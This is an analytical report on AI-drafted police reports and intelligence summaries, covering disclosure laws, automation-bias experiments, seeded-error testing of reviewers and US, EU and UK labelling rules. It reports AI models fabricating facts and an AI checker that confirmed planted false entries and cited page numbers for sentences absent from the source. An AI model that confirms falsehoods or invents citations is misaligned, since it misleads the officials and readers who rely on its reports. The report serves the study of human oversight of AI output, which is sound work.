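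California also has a rule that the AI's draft is not an officer's statement. The state Assembly added it, according to the California Legislature's *Law enforcement agencies* (2025). The rule makes it harder for a defence lawyer to treat the AI's mistakes as the officer's earlier account, so officers have less reason to object to keeping drafts.

Certification is a weaker check than it seems because reading the draft may change what the officer remembers. The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, argues that officers should record their own memories before they see the AI's version, Engadget reports. That record would also give a judge something to compare with the AI's text.

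In July 2025, EFF wrote that Draft One could not comply with SB 524 because it didn't keep the first draft. A California department that uses Draft One therefore needs a version that keeps the first draft, or another way to save it. The law doesn't require departments to publish compliance figures. A prosecutor could test compliance by requesting the first drafts behind 50 labelled reports, though this would not reveal reports where an officer had left out the label. The law also doesn't require anyone to measure how often hallucinations happen, although *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI*, from Senator Jesse Arreguín's office, quotes Arreguín, the bill's author, as saying that they happen "at significant rates".

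A Utah bill, the *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), would have made each agency publish its AI policy, including whether it required minimum editing, planted errors and limits on crime types. This would have shown residents which safeguards their police had switched off. The state Senate passed the bill 28–0, but it died in the House on March 6, according to FastDemocracy's record of the bill (2026).

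### Disclosure without a draft in Arizona

Two Arizona cases in late 2026 show that a judge may learn little from a label disclosing AI use. In one, according to ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*, a state trooper's report on a suspected drunk driver disclosed the use of a tool called Truleo and stated that all facts came from the officer's own account, but did not include the original account. Court commissioner Daniel Fenzel could not tell which statements the AI had written, found no probable cause and released the suspect.

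In the second case, police in Gilbert had used Draft One for a report on a domestic disturbance, and both the officer and a supervisor had to check it. Fenzel found probable cause for two misdemeanours but gave the evidence limited weight because he didn't know how much the AI had contributed. He rejected a felony assault charge because the report didn't contain enough facts to show that the alleged victim feared imminent injury. The original draft and the recording could have shown whether the AI had left out such facts.

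Gilbert police said they knew of no other commissioner in the county who had raised these concerns, so the rulings may reflect one person's view. But county prosecutors were already worried about what judges would accept, and two days before the Gilbert arrest they had sent police a model disclosure for officers to sign, stating that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid" for matters such as grammar and organisation. Draft One writes the first account from the audio, so an officer who signed this disclosure for one of its reports would understate the AI's role. The wording could be accurate for a tool that only tidies up an officer's own text.

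## Experiments on human checking and on AI labels

Police officers who sign AI drafts and managers who approve reports protect against errors only if they notice them. Researchers have measured how often people notice errors by giving them machine output that is sometimes wrong. Most of these experiments used images or quick decisions rather than long reports, so they are better evidence of what makes people miss errors than of how many an official would miss in a summary.

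### The arithmetic of review

Suppose 5% of AI summaries contain an error, and a reviewer catches 60% of the errors. Then 2% of the summaries (5% × 0.4) still contain one. A second reviewer who is equally good and works independently reduces that to 0.8%. If the second reviewer defers to the first and catches only 20% of the remaining errors, 1.6% of the summaries still contain an error.

Two reviewers working separately can still miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to spot. Suppose half of all errors are easy, and each reviewer catches 95% of them, while the other half are hard, and each reviewer catches 25%. Each reviewer would catch 60% of errors overall, but nearly all the errors the first one misses would be hard.

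| Review of 10,000 summaries | Errors left |
|---|---|
| None | 500 |
| One reviewer who catches 60% | 200 |
| A second, equally good reviewer, if all errors are equally hard | 80 |
| A second, equally good reviewer, if half the errors are hard | 141 |
| A second reviewer who defers and catches 20% | 160 |

Reviewers can also spoil correct summaries, for example by "correcting" an unusual drug dose that was right. Taking both effects into account:

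errors after review = error rate × (1 − share caught) + (1 − error rate) × share of correct summaries spoiled

If the reviewer introduces errors into 1% of correct summaries, review cuts an error rate of 5% to about 3%. But if only 1% of summaries contained an error before review, the same review would raise the rate to about 1.4%. Reviewers therefore have to be more careful about making changes when the software is more accurate.

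### Wrong advice in national security scenarios

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or the enemy's. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

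Participants changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice. Their familiarity with AI affected how readily they followed it. The estimated chance of a change was 19% for the least familiar, peaked at 29% for those with some familiarity, and fell to 22% for the most familiar. The researchers concluded that people who know a little about AI tend to rely on it too much.

However, the 23% shows how willing participants were to take advice, not how often bad advice misled them, since they could also change a wrong answer to a right one. They had good reason to accept help, having got an average of only 2.65 of 5 practice rounds right, barely better than chance.

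In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the comparison group followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of all trials and the cadets in 3.9%. These figures understate how often people follow wrong advice, because they also count trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice alone, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate that 18% of the comparison group and 8% of the cadets would follow it.

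The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is doubtful. The number of cadet trials, 516, is close to the total number of easier rounds in which cadets should have received AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9, or about 524). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which a cadet already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change. Still, rejecting correct advice can be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after overriding a combat system that, in their account, had correctly identified it as civilian.

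The researchers suggest that military training made the cadets more careful. This is plausible but unproven, because the cadets were also better at the task (77% right during practice, compared with 52%) and took the survey three years later. However, the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5%) as when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. If officers respond the same way on duty, telling them how well a system performed in tests could affect their decisions more than a label that only says AI was involved.

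### Professionals who received wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with the help of what the radiologists thought was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that they rated correctly:

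| Experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating to more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. But some of them would have misjudged a few of these mammograms without the suggestions, so the suggestions may not have caused every mistake. The rating scale also has several categories, and a wrong rating doesn't always mean a missed cancer.

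More recent trials found smaller effects. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course on AI diagnosed written cases with help from ChatGPT. Doctors whose advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those whose advice had no planted errors. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports that misleading AI advice reduced performance from 51.0% to 43.9% on a professional dermatology task and from 51.2% to 34.0% on an art task for non-experts. In the art task, the participants who best resisted bad advice also tended to do worse when the AI was right. People trained to distrust AI in general could therefore lose much of its benefit.

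Some researchers doubt that automation bias is a big problem for experts doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all tested experts on tasks from their own work, whereas five of the nine that did used paid online workers with no stake in the task. This is a good reason not to apply results from online workers directly to intelligence analysts. But the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar kind of task, so expertise doesn't reliably protect against automation bias.

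In an experiment with pathologists' tasks, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that time pressure seemed to increase the influence of AI advice on final judgements, while people with more professional experience relied on it less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one if doing so took extra effort. Many review screens require that extra effort, because approving a draft takes one click while rejecting it means typing an explanation. Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove that incentive to approve.

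### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 370 results from 106 experiments, supports the warning that reviewers can make good output worse. On average, people working with AI scored higher than people alone (g = 0.64, measured in standard deviations) but lower than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

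The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
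| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. The people judging hotel reviews were barely better than chance, so they could not reliably tell which of the AI's answers were wrong.

An officer who checks a summary against its source is better placed than these participants, because the source often contains the answer. Without the source, the officer has to judge whether the summary sounds plausible, which is much more like judging whether a hotel review is fake.

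Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers and found a similar pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on far fewer results, because only 171 included the AI working alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

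### Why people miss rare errors

People are more likely to miss something they seldom see. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. People stop searching sooner after many images without a target.

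People also made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied, according to a review by Lyell and Coiera that Kahn and colleagues quote. It is reasonable to check a system less closely when it is nearly always right, but doing so makes the remaining errors more dangerous.

Suppose a better model cuts the share of summaries with an error from 5% to 1%, and the reviewer's catch rate drops from 60% to 40% because errors have become rarer. The share of summaries that get past the reviewer with an error then falls from 2% to 0.6%, which is roughly a threefold reduction, compared with the fivefold reduction in the model's own errors. Nobody seems to have measured how much the catch rate for errors in AI summaries falls as they become rarer. It may fall less than in the image search, because a reviewer can compare a summary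 with its source one claim at a time.

### Measuring reviewers with seeded errors

An organization can test its reviewers by planting known errors in some summaries and counting how many they catch. Airport security agencies similarly test screeners with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

Suppose a hospital plants 50 errors over a month and reviewers catch 30, or 60%. In the same month they also find 90 real errors. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones:

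real errors missed = real errors found × (1 − share of planted errors caught) ÷ share of planted errors caught

The estimate is 90 × 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 60 missed errors. With only 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could be about 46% to 74%, so the number of missed errors could be roughly 30 to 105. Even this rough estimate is much more useful than a rule requiring a human to review everything.

The estimate's accuracy depends on how realistic the planted errors are, and they need to be more realistic than Draft One's time loop. The hospital could copy errors it has already found. Some of the planted errors should be omissions, which a reviewer won't find by checking only what the summary contains.

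Planted errors also keep reviewers alert because reviewers encounter errors more often. The catch rate measured with planted errors may therefore be higher than the rate when none are planted.

### Aids to checking

Reviewers rely less on an AI's answer when they form their own judgement before seeing it, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises earlier experiments. An analyst could read a ship's file and note the cargo, the owner and the strength of the evidence before opening the AI summary. This takes up much of the time the summary was supposed to save, so it is better suited to reports that could lead to the use of force than to routine ones.

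The evidence on whether AI explanations help people is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect in 2024, but their 2026 analysis found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem from scratch, which may explain the difference. A plausible explanation can increase trust in a wrong answer if it gives the reader nothing to check, such as a page and line reference.

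*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a tool built around such links. A deposition is a witness's sworn testimony before a trial, and the nine transcripts used in the paper averaged about 3,760 lines. An AI model first lists the key facts in the transcript, each with its page and line numbers. It then checks whether the summary includes each fact fully, partly or not at all, and whether the summary's own citations support its claims. A lawyer can click on a citation to see the passage and decide whether to add a missing fact.

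In the researchers' example, a summary states that a life insurance policy was worth $10 million. The cited passage contains the amount but does not mention life insurance. The tool marks the citation as both accurate and insufficient, so a hurried lawyer could easily be falsely reassured by the "accurate" mark.

The list of missing facts is probably the tool's most useful feature, because readers can't see what a summary left out by following links from its claims to their sources. But an AI model also compiles the list, so it won't include any fact the model misses in the transcript. The paper by Farzi and colleagues demonstrates the tool but doesn't report a test with lawyers, so it is unknown whether the tool helps people catch more errors.

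An earlier study that they cite did test legal experts, and found that highlighting the source text increased their trust and reduced their editing time. These results are not clearly good, because both could also occur if the highlights made experts check less. A proper test would plant errors in summaries and compare how many of them reviewers catch with and without links to the source text.

Links have one clear advantage if readers open them, because the original passage has not passed through the model that wrote the summary. Officers similarly received satellite data that had not passed through NORAD's faulty computers.

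### AI models as checkers

Some organizations will want another AI model to do the checking. Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model*. They planted 39 errors in a table of facts that a researcher had extracted from ten documents on health and planning policy, then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare the table carefully with the documents. The model found two of the errors, or 5%.

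It caught one of ten wrong publication dates and one of four random sentences inserted into the table. It did not notice that entries from two columns had swapped places, or that some rows described the wrong document. It often confirmed these false entries and cited page numbers for them, including for two of the random sentences, which appeared nowhere in the document.

If a checker like this were the only safeguard on summaries with a 5% error rate, 4.75% of them would still contain an error. The checker could do more harm than that, because a human reviewer who sees "confirmed, page 12" may not open page 12. A program should therefore retrieve the cited passage and show it next to the claim.

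The result is a poor guide to current models. Stewart-Evans and colleagues ran the test in autumn 2024 with one model, gave it five documents at a time and deliberately put little effort into the instructions. Bedi and colleagues reported that GPT-5 later found half of the fabrications that a doctor had marked in summaries of medical visits. But anyone who buys an AI checker can easily copy the test by planting 40 errors and counting how many it finds.

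AI checkers may also defer to authority. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) gave false findings to AI agents that read medical images, and how readily the agents deferred to a finding depended on who had supposedly made it. An AI checker might therefore be less likely to question a report if it is told that a senior analyst wrote it.

### Apple's news summaries

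Apple changed how it labelled AI summaries after they misled readers. In late 2024, iPhones began using AI to condense several notifications from an app into a line or two. In December the BBC complained that a summary of its alerts falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, accused of murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. A summary of New York Times alerts misreported a warrant for the arrest of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, as his arrest.

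A small icon identified the summaries, but they appeared under the news organization's name and logo. Readers therefore had good reason to think the BBC had reported that Mangione had shot himself, just as officers had reason to trust a chatbot's finding in a standard intelligence report.

Apple first promised to make it clearer when a text was a summary. In January 2025 it suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps and italicised those from other apps. News summaries returned with iOS 26 in September 2025. Users now choose whether to turn them on, and on the settings screen Apple warns that summarising may change a headline's meaning and tells users to verify the information.

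The warning is accurate, but a user sees it when turning the feature on, perhaps months before a false summary appears. Every summary is in italics, so the italics don't show which ones are wrong. Users can easily check a summary by expanding it to see the original alerts. Apple has not published the error rate before or after the changes, so outsiders can't tell whether the changes reduced the number of people misled.

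### How labels affect belief and trust

A good label should make readers doubt false statements more than true ones. In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested the label "AI-generated" on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label made headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline "false".

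A label like this makes readers more sceptical without making them better at telling true from false. Suppose readers believe 70% of true statements and 40% of false ones. If the label lowers both figures by five points, the gap is still 30 points. The added scepticism can help if AI text is wrong more often than other text, but it also makes a commander slightly more likely to dismiss a correct warning.

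Altay and Gilardi found that readers were sceptical because they assumed AI had written the whole article without supervision. A label should therefore explain what the AI did. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's border does this by distinguishing machine analysis from mere distribution.

Labels may not affect decisions even when they affect opinions. *Source-Dependent Deference* describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which doctors received advice written by people, some of it labelled as AI advice. Wrong advice made the doctors less accurate regardless of the label. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people were more likely to follow an adviser still in testing if they thought it was an AI than if they thought it was a human.

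Readers seldom recognise AI text without a label. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, showed research abstracts to 69 people with expertise in machine learning. AI had written some, edited others and had no part in the rest. Readers who had to guess were right 35 times out of 98 (36%), compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. They identified only 3 of the 33 abstracts that AI had written entirely.

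With disclosure, average trust on a scale from −2 to 2 rose from 0.38 to 0.78 for abstracts that people had written and from 0.28 to 0.83 for those that AI had only edited. It barely changed for abstracts written entirely by AI (0.51 to 0.54), so the data don't support the researchers' conclusion that disclosure increased trust even in these. The study did not test whether readers could spot false statements.

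Akpinar and colleagues cite 13 other experiments, by Schilke and Reimann, in which people and organizations were trusted less when they disclosed that they had used AI. An analyst who expects readers to give a labelled report less weight may therefore leave out the label, especially if nobody can tell. A log that records AI use automatically would not depend on the analyst's honesty.

Labelling only some texts can also make readers trust the others too much. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found that when some false headlines carried a warning, readers rated headlines without one as more accurate than they did when no headline carried a warning. The warnings were about falsehood, not AI, so AI labels might have a weaker effect. But if only some staff in an office label their AI text, or a law requires labels on only some texts, readers could easily mistake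 an unlabelled AI report for human work that someone has checked.

In the same research, the effect disappeared when some true headlines were marked as verified, because readers no longer had to guess what a missing warning meant. An agency could do the same by stating on every report whether someone checked it against its sources, and who did.

None of these experiments measured whether a label makes officials check a report before acting on it. An agency could test this by giving staff some summaries with labels and some without, planting errors in half of each set, and recording who opens the sources and who catches the errors.

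## Rules on labelling AI output and declaring its accuracy

Rules on AI in official reports can require a notice that AI was involved, a measurement of how often it makes errors, or both. Most require only the notice. US intelligence agencies must tell readers when AI has shaped a report, but this rule has wide exceptions, and since June 2026 it has been unclear how much of it still applies. The European Union will require developers of some AI systems to declare how accurate those systems are, but the requirement exempts military and intelligence systems and probably doesn't cover most software that summarises reports for officials.

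### The duty to tell readers

On January 17, 2025, the outgoing director of national intelligence, Avril Haines, signed Intelligence Community Directive 505. Her office (ODNI) coordinates the 18 organizations in the US intelligence community. The directive, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires these organizations to tell recipients, for example through a watermark, when AI has "produced or substantially influenced" the intelligence data they receive.

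The directive doesn't define "substantially influenced". A report written by a chatbot surely qualifies. It is less clear whether a report qualifies if AI only translated a source or chose which intercepts the analyst read, although either could introduce a serious error. The notice also doesn't have to name the tool or explain what it did, so readers may learn much less from it than from the border that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency puts on its automated products.

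Organizations may omit the notice when operations, security or the protection of sources and methods prevents it. For example, a label on a translated intercept might reveal to a foreign partner that the agency can translate that language automatically. But the directive doesn't specify who decides to omit a notice, and it doesn't require a record of the decision. By contrast, an organization that waives one of the minimum risk practices must report the waiver within three days. An inspector could count these waivers but might have no list of omitted notices.

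Most of the directive also doesn't apply to AI that is free to the public, as long as staff use it on the same terms as everyone else, no intelligence organization has modified it, and its use complies with law and policy. This spares analysts from labelling every report for which they used a free search assistant. But an analyst who must disclose using the paid version of a chatbot may not have to disclose using the free version.

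Other duties in the directive could help find errors. Staff remain responsible for analysis that draws on AI, and they must be able to challenge and reject the AI's findings. Organizations must keep data traceable from the AI's inputs to its outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". They must also periodically audit their AI's performance, although ODNI sets no measure or sample size, and only the organization's own staff need to be able to review the results. The directive's duty to track "AI provenance" concerns the models, which go into a central registry. An entry would identify the chatbot an analyst used, but not the source document for a claim about a ship's cargo.

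Responsibility is harder to assign when no person writes the report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (April 2026) described what may be the first intelligence report with no human involvement. Practice is unsettled even when analysts are involved. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said analysts were still experimenting with how to validate and cite AI's contributions.

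### Older rules on sources and uncertainty

Two directives that predate chatbots may do more than the label to expose a false claim. Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to identify the sources and methods behind their judgements, distinguish evidence from assumptions, and explain how uncertain they are. It also defines terms of probability, so that "likely" means a 55–80% chance and "very likely" means 80–95%.

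A language model can write "likely" without anyone having estimated a probability. An officer who knows the probability scale would read the word as a considered judgement that the chance is at least 55%. An analyst who uses AI to draft a report therefore has to check probability words as carefully as names and numbers.

Agencies could also use the scale to measure errors, by counting how many judgements turned out to be right. Of 100 judgements that analysts had called "likely", roughly 55 to 80 should have been right. Comparing AI-assisted reports with others in this way would show whether AI made the judgements less reliable. Directive 203 requires regular reviews of analytic products against its standards, but doesn't specifically require this count.

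Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires a numbered endnote for every source on which a judgement depends. The endnote should point to the most original usable source and give an identifier and, if there is one, a page number. An analyst who has to cite a ship's manifest for a claim about its cargo has a reason to open the manifest, and an officer who doubts the claim can check it there.

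The directive also requires agencies to keep a record of any cited source that might disappear, such as a "chat session transcript", for at least a year. This rule fits a chatbot's answer equally well, although the drafters presumably had conversations between people in mind. The investigators in Victoria had no such record when they tried to establish which parts of the child-protection report came from ChatGPT.

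Directive 206 has two large gaps, however. It covers only the kinds of analytic product that intelligence organizations designate. It also lets an agency send out a product without full sourcing in a crisis or a time-sensitive military operation if the agency reissues it with the sources within 30 days, which could be long after an operation such as boarding a ship is over.

A more specific rule, Intelligence Community Standard 206-01, governs how analysts cite public and commercial information. It took its current form on December 2, 2024. According to Federal News Network, it replaced a 2017 version that was not public. MeriTalk reports that it also applies to products that combine several kinds of intelligence.

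The standard treats AI tools as sources. Pangea Research explains that analysts must cite a tool in enough detail for readers to judge what it contributed, because a different model version, prompt or setting can change the result. For software that identifies objects in images, these details include its training data, its accuracy rate and the confidence threshold the analyst used. Babel Street, which sells open-source intelligence software, gives an example of a generative AI citation that records the platform and the prompt.

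Recording the prompt is useful because it can reveal a leading question. "Which nuclear components is this ship carrying?" may produce a very different answer from "What is this ship carrying?" An accuracy rate in the citation is even more useful, but readers need to know where it came from. A developer's result on a standard set of photographs is weak evidence of how well the software identifies trucks in a sandstorm.

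### What is still in force

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds the Biden administration's NSM-25 and its "associated guidance". Directive 505 draws heavily on NSM-25. It takes its minimum risk practices from the framework that accompanied NSM-25 and requires impact assessments consistent with both documents.

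The labelling duty probably survived, because Directive 505 cites statutes and an older executive order as its legal authority, and the duty to inform recipients doesn't refer to NSM-25. An archived copy from July 2026 of ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still includes Directive 505, though this doesn't prove that the directive is in force. The parts that import the risk practices are less secure, because the text they rely on is gone. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, objects that the new memorandum contains no comparable framework of banned uses and minimum practices.

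Directives 203 and 206 are safer because they predate NSM-25 by years, which makes it hard to call them guidance associated with it. Standard 206-01 appeared a few weeks after NSM-25 but implements Directive 206.

More changes are likely. The memorandum required a new policy on governing AI in national security systems by September 3, after which agencies must update their own rules. No public version seems to have appeared. Agencies also had until October 3 to submit standard methods for testing AI, for the White House to review before any publication. ODNI was already developing its own policy framework in March, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026).

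A presidential memorandum can't repeal a statute. One section of the U.S. Code requires the director of national intelligence to set minimum guidelines for evaluating AI models, including how to monitor and audit them. It also requires testing standards for common uses, such as translation and object detection and recognition. The examples don't include summarising, but the list isn't exhaustive. The section doesn't require agencies to tell readers the results.

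### Whether the rules covered the ship report

The false report on the Chinese ship's cargo circulated in spring 2026, before Trump's memorandum, so Directive 505 was still intact. Whether it required a notice depends on where the analyst worked and which tool they used.

| Analyst's organization | Tool | Notice required under Directive 505? |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the intelligence community | An agency's chatbot or a paid commercial one | Yes |
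| Part of the intelligence community | The Pentagon's GenAI.mil | Yes, because the analyst used it for intelligence |
| Part of the intelligence community | A free public chatbot, used within the rules | No |
| Part of the intelligence community | A free public chatbot, used against the rules | Yes, because the exemption requires lawful use |
| A military command outside the intelligence community | Any | No, unless the command's own rules require it |

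The exemption for free tools probably didn't apply. CNN's sources said the chatbot drew on secret signals intelligence, and an analyst can't lawfully give such material to a free public chatbot. If the analyst did so anyway, the notice was compulsory, but adding it would have meant admitting a serious security breach.

The analyst's employer therefore matters more. Special Operations Command is not one of the 18 organizations, but agencies such as the Defense Intelligence Agency post staff to military commands, so two analysts in the same office could have different duties to label the same text. The officer who receives it cannot easily tell which rule applied, so a missing label is weak evidence that a person did the analysis.

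If the report had carried the minimum notice, readers would have known that AI had produced or substantially influenced it, and that they shouldn't take the standard format as a sign of human analysis. But they still could not have told whether AI had identified the cargo or only tidied the layout. An endnote on the cargo would have been more useful. If it cited the manifest, an officer could have checked the claim against it, and if it cited only a chatbot, the officer would have seen that no original document directly supported the claim.

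When someone finds an error in a report, everyone who received it needs to know. ODNI lists a 2020 policy on revised and recalled intelligence products, but public accounts don't show whether anyone recalled this report.

### The Pentagon's principles and a Senate bill

Military AI outside the intelligence community falls under looser guidance. A 2021 Pentagon memo sets out six tenets for responsible AI, including verification and real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional audit agency, examined ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects in a report of October 14, 2026. The ten included tools that identify targets, process surveillance and support tactical decisions.

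According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, most of the ten project teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the guidelines. But four of the ten officials who answered GAO's survey said their project's requirements were not aligned with the guidelines. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Without monitoring, the Pentagon can't know how often a system makes errors in the field, however well it did in tests.

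Six of the ten officials said they had identified risks in using their systems in operations. A team that looks for risks will usually find some, so this isn't necessarily a bad sign. The other four may have safer systems or may not have looked as hard. Ten projects are too few to establish how common these problems are across more than 300, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, stressed that the memo is not a department instruction. By February, the division that promotes the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, leaving one person for every hundred projects. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to clarify its oversight and address the staff shortage but had not carried them out by October 22. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".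 He may be right for some systems, but the comparison is hard to make without knowing how often they fail.

In October 2026, the Republican senator Jim Banks and the Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill that would place new duties on companies that sell AI to the Pentagon. It would cover companies with AI contracts worth at least $100 million (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). They would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours of discovery. They would have to report serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour by a model within seven days of finding that the problem was material. At least every 90 days, they would also have to certify that their earlier disclosures were still accurate and complete.

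The bill mainly concerns security and, according to Vincent, doesn't require an error rate. It would probably not have revealed the ship error. The company that made the chatbot may be unable to see what analysts ask it on a classified network, and one false statement about cargo may not count as worrying behaviour. The Pentagon is better placed to measure such errors because it has both the reports and their sources.

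### Declared accuracy in Europe

The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further than the American rules. Article 15 requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems to state in the instructions for use how accurate the systems are and which metrics were used to measure this. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy. Article 14 requires the systems to be designed so that people can oversee them properly, which includes staying aware of automation bias.

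These articles cover only some systems. Some have listed uses, such as ranking emergency calls, triaging emergency patients and evaluating the reliability of evidence for the police. Others are part of regulated products such as medical devices, which may include software that warns of sepsis. The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Software that summarises reports for a minister is probably not high-risk, unless it serves one of the listed uses.

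A developer can avoid the high-risk rules even in a listed use if the system only does preparatory work and poses no significant risk. The developer would have a weak case for calling a summary preparatory if an official reads it instead of the file. Although the official still makes the decision, an omission from the summary can easily change it.

The duties were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2, 2026, and to regulated products a year later. An amending law postponed the first date to December 2, 2027, and the second to August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). So the Act doesn't yet require anyone to declare the accuracy of such a system.

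When the duty does apply, the Act doesn't prescribe how developers must measure accuracy, although it asks the European Commission to encourage common methods. A developer could report the share of all items a system classifies correctly, which can be 99% even when ten in eleven alerts are false. The declared figure also comes from the developer's own tests, and Epic's sepsis model did much worse in one hospital system than Epic had reported. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to test whether the people overseeing a system catch its errors.

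### Civilian agencies in the United States and Britain

US civilian agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. If an AI system's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety, the agency must test the system before using it and monitor it afterwards. Agencies also publish inventories of their AI uses, but they don't have to publish error rates. The memorandum exempts national security systems, although the White House wants the new policy for those systems to match it as far as is appropriate.

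Agencies can waive these practices. The Department of Homeland Security replaced its 2025 AI directive in September 2026, and the new version lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*. Critics quoted in the article objected that a waiver needs no independent review and has no expiry date.

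In Britain, central government departments must publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. The template includes a field for the model's performance, so this is one of the few rules that could make an accuracy figure public. But departments choose which figure to give, and they can withhold information for reasons such as national security. Police forces take part voluntarily, so the rule didn't require West Midlands Police to publish anything about Copilot.

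| Rule | Notice to readers | Measured error rate | Who receives the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 505 | Yes, with exceptions | Audits of performance, with no set measure | The organization's own staff |
| Standard 206-01 | Yes, in the citation | An accuracy rate for some tools | The report's readers |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13–15 | No | Yes, for high-risk systems | The organization using the system |
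| US civilian agencies | No general duty for internal reports | Testing and monitoring of high-impact systems | The agency |
| UK transparency records | A public record, but no label on each report | A field for performance, with no set measure | The public |

None of these rules requires an organization to measure errors in its finished summaries and tell readers what it found. State laws on police reports in California and Utah don't either.

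### A specimen error statement

The following statement is for an imaginary ministry that uses AI to summarise incident files for its senior officials. Every number in it is invented.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Service | Summaries of up to 200 words, written by AI from incident files and reviewed by a duty analyst |
| Version | Model A, prompt version 14, in use throughout the quarter |
| Volume | 12,000 summaries released in the quarter |
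| Sample | 600 released summaries, chosen at random |
| Method | Two checkers separately compared each draft and released summary with the full file, and a third settled disagreements |
| Serious error | A fabrication, omission or distortion that could change the reader's decision |
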